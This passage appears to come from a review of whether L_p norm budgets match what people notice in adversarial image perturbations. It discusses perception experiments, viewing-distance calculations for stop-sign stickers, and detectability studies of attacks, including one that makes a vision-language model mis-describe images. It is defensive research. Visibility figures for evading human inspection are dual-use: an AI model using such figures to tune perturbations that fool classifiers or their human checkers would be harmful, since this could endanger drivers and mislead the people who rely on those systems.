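One way to arrive at the formula is through probability. Suppose that detector i, with sensitivity S_i, misses a pattern of contrast c with probability exp(−(c × S_i)^m), and that the detectors work independently. The observer misses the pattern only if all of them do, so the probabilities multiply:

exp(−c^m × (S₁^m + … + S_n^m)).

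This is exactly how a single detector would behave if its sensitivity were (S₁^m + … + S_n^m)^(1/m). The exponent m describes how abruptly a detector goes from missing a pattern to detecting it as contrast increases. Not everyone accepts this derivation. Baldwin and Meese found that sensitivity grew with about the fourth root of the number of pattern elements, which matches the formula for m = 4, but explained it by filtering, squaring and an internal template that directs attention to the area of the pattern.

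Whatever the mechanism, the exponent determines how much easier a pattern is to detect when it has more spots. If a pattern has sixteen equally visible spots, an exponent of 1 makes it sixteen times as easy to detect as one spot, an exponent of 2 makes it four times as easy, and an exponent of 4 makes it twice as easy. With L_∞, the pattern is no easier to detect than a single spot.

Researchers choose the exponent by fitting it to observers' responses. In *Summation of perceptual cues in natural visual scenes*, To, Lovell and colleagues (2008) report that about 3.5 works best for gratings and that other researchers used 4 to predict whether people would detect objects in natural scenes. Their own experiment used easily visible changes. Observers rated how different two photographs looked when, for example, an object's colour, its position, or both had changed. Adding the two separate ratings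 overestimated the rating for the combined change, and taking the larger one slightly underestimated it. Across 704 sets of photographs, the best exponent was 2.84, and the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.96. The test is less demanding than that correlation suggests, because all these rules predict nearly the same rating when one change is much larger than the other.

An exponent of about 3 lies between L_2 and L_∞, so the choice of p in research on adversarial examples may be part of the problem. Applied to the raw pixels of the opening pair, an exponent of 3 gives about 179 for the brightening and 557 for the black square, which at least puts the two in the right order. But the narrow and wide stripes tie for every exponent, so the fault there must lie in what goes into the formula.

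Models of vision pool visual responses, which are computed from the image in several stages. Nielsen and Wandell (1988), in *Discrete analysis of spatial-sensitivity models*, list the first stages: the eye's optics blur the pattern, the light-sensitive cells sample it, and later cells combine the samples. For grey images, Ramirez and Watson's model in *A Standard Observer for Spatial Vision* has only three steps. It converts pixel values to contrast, weakens each spatial frequency according to the contrast sensitivity curve, and pools the result with an exponent of about 2.9. The weakening step would almost erase the narrow stripes and leave the wide ones. Ramirez and Watson found that the errors of such models shrank as they added features of this kind, and they left masking and adaptation to light for later versions. Watson and Ahumada (2005), in *A standard model for foveal detection of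 spatial contrast*, fitted similar models to thresholds from 16 observers for 43 patterns.

More recent models include more of the factors discussed above. The sensitivity function in *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a program that predicts visible differences between videos, accounts for colour, area, luminance, flicker and distance from the point of gaze, and its designers fitted it to 19 sets of measurements. Some measures regarded as perceptual do less well. Mantiuk (2025) tested 34 such measures in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* and found that SSIM gives too much weight to fine detail, while LPIPS predicts masking.

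The L_p norms fail largely because researchers apply a reasonable pooling formula to raw pixels. Filtering the images first would repair many of the type I and type II mismatches for digital noise. It would help less with shifts, because the filtered images would still be compared point by point, and with stickers and shadows, whose contrast is far above threshold. Peli (1991) describes an experiment in which observers matched the contrast of two clearly visible gratings of different frequencies. The observers set both gratings to nearly the same physical contrast, even though they were much more sensitive to one than to the other. A threshold curve is therefore little help in predicting how prominent an obvious mark will look. Mantiuk found that existing measures generally fail to reproduce this effect.

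### Viewing distance

Contrast sensitivity depends on spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, which changes with the observer's distance. A perturbation's visibility can therefore change with distance even though its norm stays the same. This matters a great deal for road signs because drivers' distance from them changes as they approach.

Suppose that an attacker computes a perturbation as an image of 300 by 300 pixels and prints it on a stop sign 75 cm wide. Each pixel is then 2.5 mm wide. The usual standard of good eyesight, 20/20 vision, corresponds to seeing details one arcminute across, a sixtieth of a degree. A width of 2.5 mm covers one arcminute at about 8.6 metres:

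2.5 mm / tan(1/60°) ≈ 8.6 m.

A driver who could make out the pattern only at 8.6 metres would see it too late. A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) covers that distance in about 0.64 seconds, and if the attack has worked, the car isn't slowing down. Even under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would need nearly 13 metres to stop.

A sticker 10 cm wide on the same sign covers one arcminute at about 344 metres, nearly 26 seconds away at the same speed.

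This is a rough acuity calculation, and the real distances could be longer or shorter. Many people see better than 20/20. At the average limit of 94 pixels per degree that Ashraf and colleagues measured, an observer could tell the 2.5 mm pixels apart at about 13.5 metres, or one second away. But both limits assume strong contrast, and adversarial noise is usually faint. If neighbouring pixels alternate between slightly lighter and slightly darker, one cycle is 5 mm wide. The observer would have to stand about 1.1 metres from the sign for this pattern to reach Campbell and Robson's best frequency of 4 cycles per degree.

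Coarser noise can be seen from farther away. Blotches ten pixels wide would be 2.5 cm across on the sign and cover one arcminute at 86 metres, which leaves the driver more than six seconds before reaching the sign. Physical attacks, which have to work through a camera, tend to use coarse patterns like these. In a virtual-reality test, the headset's resolution further limits the detail the driver can see.

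Visual acuity hardly limits a driver's ability to see a sticker. Even 10 degrees from the point of gaze, where resolution is poorer, a driver could in principle make out a high-contrast 10 cm mark from more than 200 metres away, about fifteen seconds before reaching it.

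## Measuring the point at which people notice a change

An experimenter can test whether a distance measure matches human vision without knowing the right budget for it. If the measure matches, a given observer will start to notice every kind of change to a given photograph at the same distance. If scattered dots become visible at a distance of 500 and an overall fading at 5,000, no single budget suits both. Sen and colleagues based their experiment on this idea.

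Let a_v be the strength at which an average observer first notices a pattern of changes v in an original image x₀. The score for a distance d is then

κ(d) = largest d(x₀ + a_v·v, x₀) / smallest d(x₀ + a_v·v, x₀),

where v ranges over all possible patterns. If d is right, the just noticeable images form a sphere around the original and κ is 1. In the example of the dots and the fading, κ is at least 10.

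Nobody can test every pattern, and Sen and colleagues point out that a κ based on a few patterns understates the true value, because adding a pattern can only widen the range. Random errors in the measured thresholds have the opposite effect and would push κ above 1 even for a perfect measure. Such errors could explain a κ of 1.2 but are very unlikely to explain a κ of 10.

### Three photographs and ten patterns

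The experiment used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat familiar from earlier papers on adversarial examples. Each measured 299 by 299 pixels. Observers saw ten patterns of change on each photograph.

| Pattern | Values changed |
|---|---|
| Red value of the central pixel | 1 |
| Red value of one random pixel | 1 |
| Red values of 288 random pixels | 288 |
| All three values of 96 random pixels | 288 |
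| 288 red values around the animal's eyes | 288 |
| All values in a central block of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 |
| All values in a central block of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 |
| All values in the photograph | 268,203 |
| FGSM noise | computed by the attack |
| PGD noise | computed by the attack |

In the first eight patterns, step *a* raises every affected value below 128 by *a* levels and lowers all other affected values by the same amount. No value can leave the 0–255 range within 128 steps, so none needed clipping. When the rule applies to the whole photograph, the picture fades towards mid-grey.

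The researchers made the two kinds of adversarial noise by running each attack against the classifier Inception V3 and scaling the result so that each step added an L_2 length of 127.5. For FGSM, each step changes each pixel value by about a quarter of a level.

Participants began each trial with the original photograph. The right arrow key strengthened the change by one step, and the left arrow key weakened it. They submitted the picture when they thought it had become just noticeably different from the original. To compare the two, they had to remember the original or go back to it. The researchers did not tell them what kind of change to expect or how many steps they had taken. Participants could give up if they still saw no difference after 128 steps of a simple pattern.

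Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which a different photograph stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept only the 42 who responded between steps 18 and 22 in all four checks. They suspect that responses just before or after step 20 came from held-down keys repeating. If so, other thresholds may also be off by a step or two, which matters more for a threshold of 6 than for one of 57.

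### The cat and the panda at a budget of 8

The type I mismatch on the cat came from the block of 8 by 12 pixels, about 0.1 per cent of the picture. The block only fades a small patch towards grey and was not designed to fool Inception V3. Yet the classifier classified the cat as a lynx from 20 levels, while the median observer did not notice the change until 35.

Two details make the case less alarming. The threshold of 35 is a median, so about half the observers noticed the block at or before that point, and some may have seen it at 20. Lynxes and cats are also closely related, so confusing them is a much milder error than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

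The median observer noticed FGSM noise on the panda at about 4 levels, so lowering the budget from 8 to 3 would exclude the visible noise there. But it would also put the budget further below the threshold for the cat, where the median observer doesn't notice changes of up to 34 levels. Sen and colleagues conclude that the distance measure is at fault, because the threshold depends on the pattern and there may be no budget that is correct for all patterns.

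A much earlier estimate differs even more. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated by eye that the changes made by one attack became visible at an L_∞ norm of about 100. The attack mainly changed the part of the picture containing the object.

Replacing L_∞ with L_2 reverses the order of the two cases. At their thresholds, the cat's block has an L_2 norm of about 594 and the panda's noise has one of about 2,070. The noise is therefore about three and a half times as large as the block under L_2, although the block is almost nine times as large as the noise under L_∞. The comparison is rough because the two cases use different photographs.

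### κ for norms and other measures

Sen and colleagues calculated κ for pixel norms and for three other kinds of measure. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to reshape one image, treated as a heap of pixel values, into the other. SSIM scores structural similarity, so they subtracted it from 1 to get a distance. The third kind compares the 2,048 numbers that Inception V3 computes just before it chooses a label.

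Because some participants gave up, the researchers estimated each threshold in two ways. They took the median among those who noticed the change. They also took the first quartile among all participants, assigning an infinite threshold to everyone who gave up. Each cell below gives κ from the median, then from the first quartile.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 73,853 / 84,379 | 499,559 / 23,752 | 46,460 / 31,787 |
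| L_2 | 142.6 / 163 | 95.7 / 45.9 | 89.7 / 61.4 |
| L_3 | 17.8 / 20.3 | 11.9 / 5.7 | 11.2 / 7.6 |
| L_∞ | 14 / 17.1 | 14.3 / 21.6 | 14 / 24.2 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 / 79,777 | 48,210 / 23,300 | 42,919 / 30,031 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 / 16,353 | 56,933 / 255,502 | 11,786 / 68,609 |
| Network features, L_1 | 476 / 577 | 854 / 442 | 389 / 341 |
| Network features, L_2 | 512 / 704 | 683 / 355 | 381 / 329 |
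| Network features, L_∞ | 575 / 496 | 627 / 341 | 355 / 297 |

Every κ is far above 1. L_3 has the lowest κ for the macaw and the cat under both estimates, and L_∞ has the lowest for the panda.

Distances between network features predict poorly what people notice, partly because an attack is designed to change what the network computes. In the macaw image, changes to 288 scattered red values became noticeable at an L_2 feature distance of 1.8, while PGD noise became noticeable only at 13.6. Two images can therefore look almost the same to a person but be far apart in the network's features.

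Comparing κ across different kinds of measure can mislead. Squaring a distance squares its κ, even though the squared distance allows exactly the same images once the budget is squared too. On the panda, squaring L_2 would raise its κ from 142.6 to 20,335. For small changes, 1 − SSIM grows roughly with the square of the change, so its square root is the fairer comparison. Taking the square root lowers its κ from 27,913 to 167, close to the L_2 figure. The pixel norms can be compared directly, because doubling a change doubles all of them.

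In the preprint, Sen and colleagues ranked the measures differently. They divided each just noticeable distance by the size of the original image under the same measure and looked for the smallest standard deviation, which L_3 had. This criterion can favour a measure that makes all the changes small relative to the photograph, even if they differ greatly from one another. In his doctoral dissertation, *Learning with the Help of a Teacher*, Sen (2020) also concludes that no measure in use is suitable and that L_3 is the best approximation.

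### Changing the exponent

An obvious response is to look for a better value of p. The following calculation uses only figures from Sen and colleagues, who do not publish it themselves.

In the simple patterns, every affected value moves by the same a levels. If s values change, the L_p norm is a × s^(1/p). Under L_1, L_2 and L_3, the smallest just noticeable distance comes from a change to one value and the largest from fading the whole photograph. Let a_one and a_all be the steps at which people notice these two changes, and let D be 268,203, the number of values in the photograph. Then

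κ = (a_all / a_one) × D^(1/p).

For L_2, D^(1/2) is about 518, so the panda's κ of 142.6 implies that a_all / a_one is about 0.275. The L_1 and L_3 figures imply the same ratio. The preprint gives a median of 9.5 levels for fading the whole panda, so the median for changing one value must have been 34.5 levels among those who noticed it. People needed a change about 3.6 times stronger when it affected one value instead of all of them, whereas L_2 predicts a factor of 518.

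The two distances become equal when D^(1/p) is about 3.63, which happens at

p = ln 268,203 / ln 3.63 ≈ 9.7.

At an exponent of 9.7, the panda's just noticeable distance is 34.5 for both the single value and the whole photograph, but about 103 for the 288 scattered red values, 17 for the large block and 14.5 for the FGSM noise. The largest is still seven times the smallest. The same calculation gives exponents of about 7.4 for the macaw and 7.1 for the cat, so 9.7 is not right for the other photographs either. With the first-quartile estimates, the three exponents range from about 5 to 11.

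The L_1 κ printed for the macaw, 499,559, is probably a misprint. Under the formula, the macaw's L_2 figure implies an a_all / a_one of about 0.185, which should give an L_1 κ of about 49,600. The median L_2 distance for fading the whole macaw was 4,402, or 8.5 levels per value. Together with a one-value threshold of 46 levels, that gives 49,559, the printed number with one 9 removed. The printed value would require a one-value threshold of about 4.56 levels, but the median of whole-number steps has to be a whole number or end in .5. The accepted manuscript by Sen and colleagues also has 499,559, so the error was probably there before typesetting. Correcting it does not change the conclusion.

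Sen and colleagues rule out every exponent more directly, by comparing patterns that change the same number of values. Two such patterns have the same norm for every p when they change each value by the same amount, so if any L_p norm predicted what people notice, people would notice both at the same step. On the cat, people noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, and to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. On the panda, they noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 57.5 levels, and to all three values of 96 scattered pixels at 31. Both differences were too large to put down to chance (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴), even allowing for the nine tests the researchers ran.

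L_p norms also fail to predict the result for the large block on the panda. At the same step, fading the whole photograph has a larger norm than fading the block, whatever the exponent, but people noticed the block sooner, at a median of 6 levels compared with 9.5. Fading the block creates edges that fading the whole photograph does not, and Sen and colleagues suspect that the black and white panda made those edges stand out.

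### Leaving out the one-value patterns

The largest κ values depend on the least reliable data. Participants gave up in 50.8 per cent of trials with the central red value and 51.6 per cent of trials with the random one, compared with 13.2 per cent over all patterns. These two patterns account for nearly four-fifths of all the trials in which participants gave up. Taking the median only among those who noticed a change makes the threshold too low, because it leaves out everyone who would have needed a stronger change. The macaw's κ for L_2 differs by a factor of two depending on whether the estimate accounts for these people.

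The preprint reports enough medians to calculate a minimum κ for the panda with one-value patterns excluded. Adding the other three patterns could only raise that minimum.

| Change to the panda | Levels at the median threshold (L_∞) | L_1 | L_2 | L_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
| All values of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| Block of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
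| Whole photograph | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| FGSM noise | about 4 | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 14 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

L_1 and L_2 now look much less bad than the published κ values suggest, and L_3 is clearly better than L_∞. The best exponent for these five patterns is about 3.8, close to the values of 3 to 4 that vision scientists use to pool visual responses. Even with that exponent, the largest distance at threshold is 2.8 times the smallest. A defender could not fix this by adjusting the budget, because a limit low enough to exclude the visible block would also exclude scattered dots at little more than a third of the level at which people notice them.

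The other photographs also provide comparisons that do not depend on one-value changes. On the macaw, people noticed PGD noise at an L_2 distance of 1,049 and fading of the whole picture at 4,402. On the cat, the median threshold was 35 levels for the small block and 12 for the large one, but the two would be equal if L_∞ distance predicted what people notice.

### How far the thresholds can be trusted

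The first limitation Sen and colleagues list is their small sample of three photographs. They also note that their participants could always look back at the original, which a real inspector may not have.

Participants used their own screens, and the researchers did not control brightness or viewing distance, so the figures of 4 and 35 levels depend partly on those conditions. The ratios between patterns are more dependable, because each person judged all ten patterns, presumably on one screen. But a dim or distant screen hides fine dots more than a large block, so even these ratios might change in a laboratory.

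The participants also decided for themselves what counted as just noticeable, so one person may have submitted at the first suspicion while another waited to be sure. A forced-choice test, in which people must pick the altered image from a pair, avoids this problem.

The threshold also depends on the kind of picture. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compare their threshold of 0.23 degrees for shifted photographs with the 0.024 degrees that earlier researchers measured using simple artificial patterns.

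### Searching for the most and least visible changes

Sen and colleagues chose most of their patterns by hand. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, had already used a more systematic method under better-controlled conditions. They started with a model f that turns an image x into a list of visual responses. For a small change of fixed L_2 length, they looked for the direction in which the responses change most and the direction in which they change least. These directions are eigenvectors of the matrix

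J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x),

where ∂f/∂x describes how each response changes with each pixel. If the eigenvalue for a direction is λ, the model predicts a threshold proportional to 1/√λ. An eigenvalue 100 times larger therefore means a threshold ten times lower.

The researchers then measured the thresholds for six photographs on a calibrated display. Observers saw the original and the altered image for one second each, in random order, with a half-second blank screen in between, and had to say which looked more distorted. The threshold was the strength of the alteration at which they were right 75 per cent of the time, estimated from 120 trials for each pattern. Ten observers took part in one set of measurements and 19 in another.

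Berardino and colleagues used a baseline model that leaves the pixels as they are, so it amounts to L_2 distance and predicts that all changes of equal length are equally visible. The 19 observers tested patterns from several models that the researchers had fitted to ratings of image quality. Each of these models predicted the most visible change, the least visible change or both better than the baseline did. This evidence against L_2 doesn't depend on uncalibrated screens, on people giving up or on changes to a single value.

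The study also shows why fitting human ratings is not enough. A neural network with 436,908 parameters and a 12-parameter model of early visual processing predicted the ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.82. But the smaller model was much better at finding changes that people could easily see and changes they could barely see. Attackers also look for unusual changes, so a measure that works on ordinary distortions may fail on adversarial ones. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) notes that the method cannot separate two models whose most and least visible changes are similar.

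### Newer measurements

No one appears to have repeated Sen and colleagues' experiment with more photographs. *JLD* (2026) supports their objection to L_2, although with ratings instead of thresholds. It compares distortions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for images of the same size depends only on the L_2 norm of the change. A brightening and a lens blur with nearly equal PSNR received average human scores of 4.4 and 1.2, where higher is better. Both changes were large, with a root mean square of about 21 levels, so the L_2 norm also fails to predict how bad a plainly visible change looks.

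Other recent studies test whether people can see noise at a few fixed strengths. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which tests models of the brain against brain scan data, used a pilot discrimination test to confirm that noise at an ε of 5 was below the detection threshold. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a much larger survey, in which 330 people judged images with noise budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

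*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise meant to stop image generators from imitating photographs of faces. Participants compared 30 pairs of original and altered photographs at each noise budget. At 8 levels, they were right 60.8 per cent of the time, which the paper treats as close to threshold. At 4 levels, they were wrong 65 per cent of the time. The paper calls this chance performance, but guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so the participants may have been biased towards one answer. The results suggest that this noise was harder to see on faces than FGSM noise on the panda, where the median threshold was about 4 levels. But the two experiments used different noise and different tasks, and testing fixed levels can't establish the point at which people begin to notice noise.

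## Spotting, ranking and naming altered images

In many experiments, researchers fix the strength of a change and ask people whether an image has been altered, which of several altered copies looks most like the original, or what the image shows. The first task, spotting, tests whether people can detect the change. The second, ranking, tests whether a distance orders changes as people do, and it does not require a threshold. The third, naming, tests only whether people can still recognise the object.

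### Noise on photographs of birds

The largest spotting experiment here is the survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel, and asked each person to judge whether each of 50 bird images had been altered. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and with adversarial noise at L_∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Participants first saw an unaltered photograph paired with one that had 8 levels of noise, then a second pair with 1 level of noise to show how hard the task could be.

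People almost always missed the faintest noise. At 4 levels, they identified more than half of the altered images, which fits the median threshold of about 4 levels for FGSM noise on the panda. At 8 levels, they identified more than 80 per cent. The paper gives the rates for 1 and 2 levels, and for false alarms (unaltered photographs that people called altered), only in a graph.

The rise with ε is evidence that the L_∞ norm helps predict what people notice. A general readiness to answer "altered" can't explain the difference between levels, because each participant judged all five versions and that readiness would have raised the rate at every level. But L_1 and L_2 normally rise with ε too when the attack and the photographs stay the same, so the result doesn't favour L_∞ over either of them.

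Seeing each bird five times also helped participants, because anyone who remembered a clean-looking version could judge the others against it.

### Hits and false alarms

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Four-fifths of the images in the bird survey were altered, so a participant who answered "altered" for every image would have been right 80 per cent of the time and had a perfect detection rate at every level. The table shows two less extreme, imaginary participants who each judge ten altered and ten unaltered images.

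| | Altered images called altered | Unaltered images called altered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2.12 |
| Participant B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.32 |

Both detect 80 per cent of the altered images, but B calls almost everything altered and can barely tell the two kinds apart. Psychologists often combine the two rates in a single measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

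d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the participant cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones.

False alarms were probably uncommon in the bird survey, because people rarely answered "altered" even for photographs with noise of 1 level. They presumably did so no more often for untouched photographs.

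Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They tested M-Attack-V2, their method of adding noise to a photograph so that an AI system describes it as something else. Participants judged 25 altered and 25 unaltered images, and the percentages are averages over ten groups of participants. The paper does not calculate d′, so the values here are derived from those averages.

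| | Budget of 8 levels | Budget of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images called altered | 27.4 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Unaltered images called altered | 6.9 per cent | 2 per cent |
| d′ | 0.88 | 1.85 |

When ε doubled, people detected the noise about one and a half times as often. They also raised fewer false alarms, so d′, which takes both rates into account, roughly doubled. As in the bird survey, a larger ε made one attack's noise easier to see.

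Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants did not flag 58 per cent of the altered images at 16 levels, even though they were looking for alterations. The low false-alarm rate suggests that this was partly because participants were cautious. In a set of 50, they typically flagged ten or eleven altered images and at most one unaltered image, so about 95 per cent of the images they flagged were altered. Under the bell-curve model behind d′, equally sensitive but less cautious people could have caught 82 per cent of the altered images, but would also have flagged 18 per cent of the unaltered ones.

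The bird survey paper suggests that noise of 8 levels may be too obvious for a truly successful attack, while Zhao and colleagues describe their perturbations as hard to detect at up to 16. At 8 levels, the detection rate was over 80 per cent in the bird survey and 27.4 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' study. If the two groups of participants had been equally sensitive, those in the bird survey would have wrongly flagged more than 48 per cent of the unaltered photographs, which is hard to reconcile with their almost always missing the faintest noise. Noise of 8 levels therefore seems to have been more visible in the bird survey, but the attacks, photographs and instructions all differed, and any of them could have caused the gap.

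### Four attacks at a budget of 16

Zhao and colleagues' second study removes most of those differences by comparing four attacks at the same L_∞ budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

The paper also lists two average norms for each attack, which appear to be L_1 and L_2 norms divided by image size. The table converts them to levels per pixel value. These averages describe each attack's output in general and may differ slightly from the averages for the images participants saw.

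| Attack | Images picked as altered | Average absolute change | Root mean square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84 per cent | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 54 per cent | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32 per cent | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| M-Attack | 30 per cent | 7.9 | 9.4 |

Participants picked AnyAttack's images more than two and a half times as often as those of either version of M-Attack, although the attacks had equal L_∞ budgets. If equal budgets made the changes equally noticeable, participants would have picked about half of each attack's images. Among the spotting experiments, this is the most direct evidence that L_∞ distance doesn't predict what people notice when images come from different attack methods.

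Ten participants are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If people had picked 20 images at random, each attack's percentage would typically have fallen within about 4.4 points of 50, and 84 percent is almost eight times that far from 50. The ranking is less certain to hold for other photographs, because each participant saw only ten images from each attack, and a few unusually smooth or detailed pictures could shift the result.

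Because everyone had to pick 20 of 40 images, the four rates had to average 50 per cent regardless of how visible the noise was. Someone who saw noise in 30 images had to leave out ten, and someone who saw it in 12 had to guess eight more. The percentages can therefore rank the attacks but cannot show how often people would detect each one in ordinary use. M-Attack-V2's rate was 42 per cent in the first study, where its images were mixed with unaltered ones, and 32 per cent in this one, where they were mixed with images from more visible attacks.

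Part of the difference between attacks comes from how fully they use the budget. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that, for human observers, the size of a change depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest single change. SSA-CWA changes pixel values by almost the full 16 levels on average, and M-Attack by about half as much.

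Switching to L_1 or L_2 only partly solves the problem. By both measures, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA change images more than the two versions of M-Attack do, which matches the participants' ordering. But SSA-CWA's changes are also larger than AnyAttack's by both measures, although participants picked AnyAttack's images much more often. M-Attack-V2's changes are 26 per cent larger than M-Attack's by one measure and 19 per cent larger by the other, yet participants picked the two at nearly the same rate.

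### Choosing the closest copies

Salamati and colleagues used rankings because people are better at stating preferences than at putting a number on similarity. In each round of their search for adversarial images, a program generates altered copies of a picture and blacks out those that the classifier still labels correctly. A person then picks the remaining copies that look most like the original, and the program uses those picks to generate the next round. In one version, the person made 180 such choices.

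A search like this would be of limited use if its result depended heavily on who picked the images, so the researchers asked 20 students and researchers to look at ten pictures of traffic signs, animals or vehicles. Each picture appeared with up to 20 altered copies, all misclassified, and the observers picked the five that looked most like the original. The researchers also found the five copies closest to the original by L_1 norm.

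On average, an observer's picks differed from the group average by 0.73 of a choice, while the L_1 selection differed from it by 1.18. Salamati and colleagues conclude that people agree well with one another and that the L_1 ranking differs from theirs. Both conclusions are true, but the gap is small. The figures imply that two observers disagreed on about 0.77 picks out of five and that L_1 disagreed with an observer on 1.18, so L_1 chose nearly four of the same five images as a typical person.

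How much better L_1 did than chance depends on the number of copies shown. With 20 copies, five random picks would differ from an observer's on 3.75 images on average, so L_1's disagreement of 1.18 would be impressive. With only seven, random picks would differ on 1.43, and L_1 would be hardly better than chance. Some pictures may have appeared with far fewer than 20 copies, because the researchers removed every copy that the classifier still labelled correctly.

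The observers' comparison was also fairly easy, because all the copies of a picture came from the same search and so had similar kinds of changes. A norm that orders such copies well may still be a poor way to compare noise with a change of colour. Salamati and colleagues noticed this problem when noise with an average change of 4 per cent made the classifier read a stop sign as "no entry" but also made the picture look fuzzy. They then tried darkening the red, green and blue parts of the image by different amounts instead.

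The guided search succeeded on 73.3 per cent of images against a network trained on handwritten digits to resist L_∞ changes of up to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. FGSM, restricted to the same limit, succeeded on 10 per cent. The search had no norm limit, and the researchers accepted any image that people could still read correctly. The result therefore shows that many legible adversarial images fooled the network despite its training, but people may well have noticed the changes.

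### Naming handwritten digits and objects

Sharif and colleagues ran three naming studies, one each for L_0, L_2 and L_∞, with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose the best of ten labels for 25 small images of handwritten digits or objects, which appeared at their original size and at two and four times that size. The researchers divided participants into three groups:

- One group saw unaltered images.
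- Another saw adversarial images designed to fool a neural network but not people.
- The third saw images designed to mislead both.

Both altered sets had to stay within the same norm threshold, so comparing them tests whether staying within that threshold preserves an image's meaning. If people can still read the images designed to fool only the network but misread those designed to fool both the network and people, the norm does not determine whether an image keeps its meaning.

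The clearest result concerns L_0. When about 4 per cent of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit were changed, an amount comparable to earlier work, people named the digit correctly only 3 per cent of the time. Guessing among ten labels would give 10 per cent, so most people must have read the image as some other digit rather than just being unsure what it showed.

This is less surprising given the size of the images. They measured 28 by 28 pixels, so 4 per cent is about 31 pixels, enough for a stroke two pixels wide and about fifteen long. L_0 does not limit how dark each pixel becomes, and a stroke of that size can easily turn one digit into another.

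Unaltered images of different handwritten digits can also be close together. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 whose L_2 distance is 3.21 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Lightening every black pixel of that 7 by 0.3 and darkening every white one by 0.3 gives an L_2 distance of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. The faded 7 is still easy to read, but in L_2 distance it is more than two and a half times as far from the original as the 9 is.

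L_∞ does better here because the faded copy is at a distance of 0.3 and the 9 is at 0.996. L_∞ works well for digits because adding or removing a stroke usually changes some pixels from nearly black to nearly white. Goodfellow notes that L_0 and L_1 can do better in other examples.

### Changing what people see in photographs

Photographs have far more pixels than these digits, and for years researchers found it hard to use small perturbations to change what people called the objects in them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues did fool people, but showed them the images for only about 70 milliseconds. Sharif and colleagues add that the perturbations in that study were larger than those commonly found in practice.

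Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained a much stronger effect by changing which network computed the perturbation. They compared a standard image classifier with networks of the same architecture that had trained on adversarial images, which made them more robust. They used PGD to alter the same photographs, within the same L_2 budgets, to make each network misclassify them.

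In all, 119 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. At an L_2 budget of 30, perturbations from the standard network had very little effect on their answers. With perturbations from a robust network trained at a budget of 3, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original photograph.

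Both cases used the same photographs and L_2 limit and differed only in the pattern of changes. This is strong evidence that L_2 distance does not reliably predict people's answers across different methods of altering images. It was still informative within one method, because raising the limit for images made with the robust network changed more answers.

In a second test, the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal. At the same budget of 30, participants chose the intended category 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing. Blending in part of a photograph of the intended animal, up to the same L_2 limit, did not have this effect. The disruption was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the brief display does not seem to explain the results.

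A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs, which was typically about 130 in this study, where pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 because they estimated that random changes up to that size don't alter people's answers. But it corresponds to a root mean square change of about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. The usual L_∞ budget of 8 levels allows an L_2 distance of only about 12 for images of this size, so the experiment does not show that attacks within that budget can change what people see to the same extent.

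Many of these images are not adversarial in the usual sense either, because if people see a cat after the change, the label "cat" is correct. The opposite error, which researchers call an invariance attack, occurs when people see a new object but the network's label does not change. Gaziv and colleagues cite 2020 work by Tramèr, Behrmann and others on this problem as a special case in which small changes do alter human answers.

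Sharif and colleagues warned that a defender may teach a network to make invariance errors. They altered digits to mislead people, and a network that kept its original answers on those digits would disagree with about 97 per cent of human responses.

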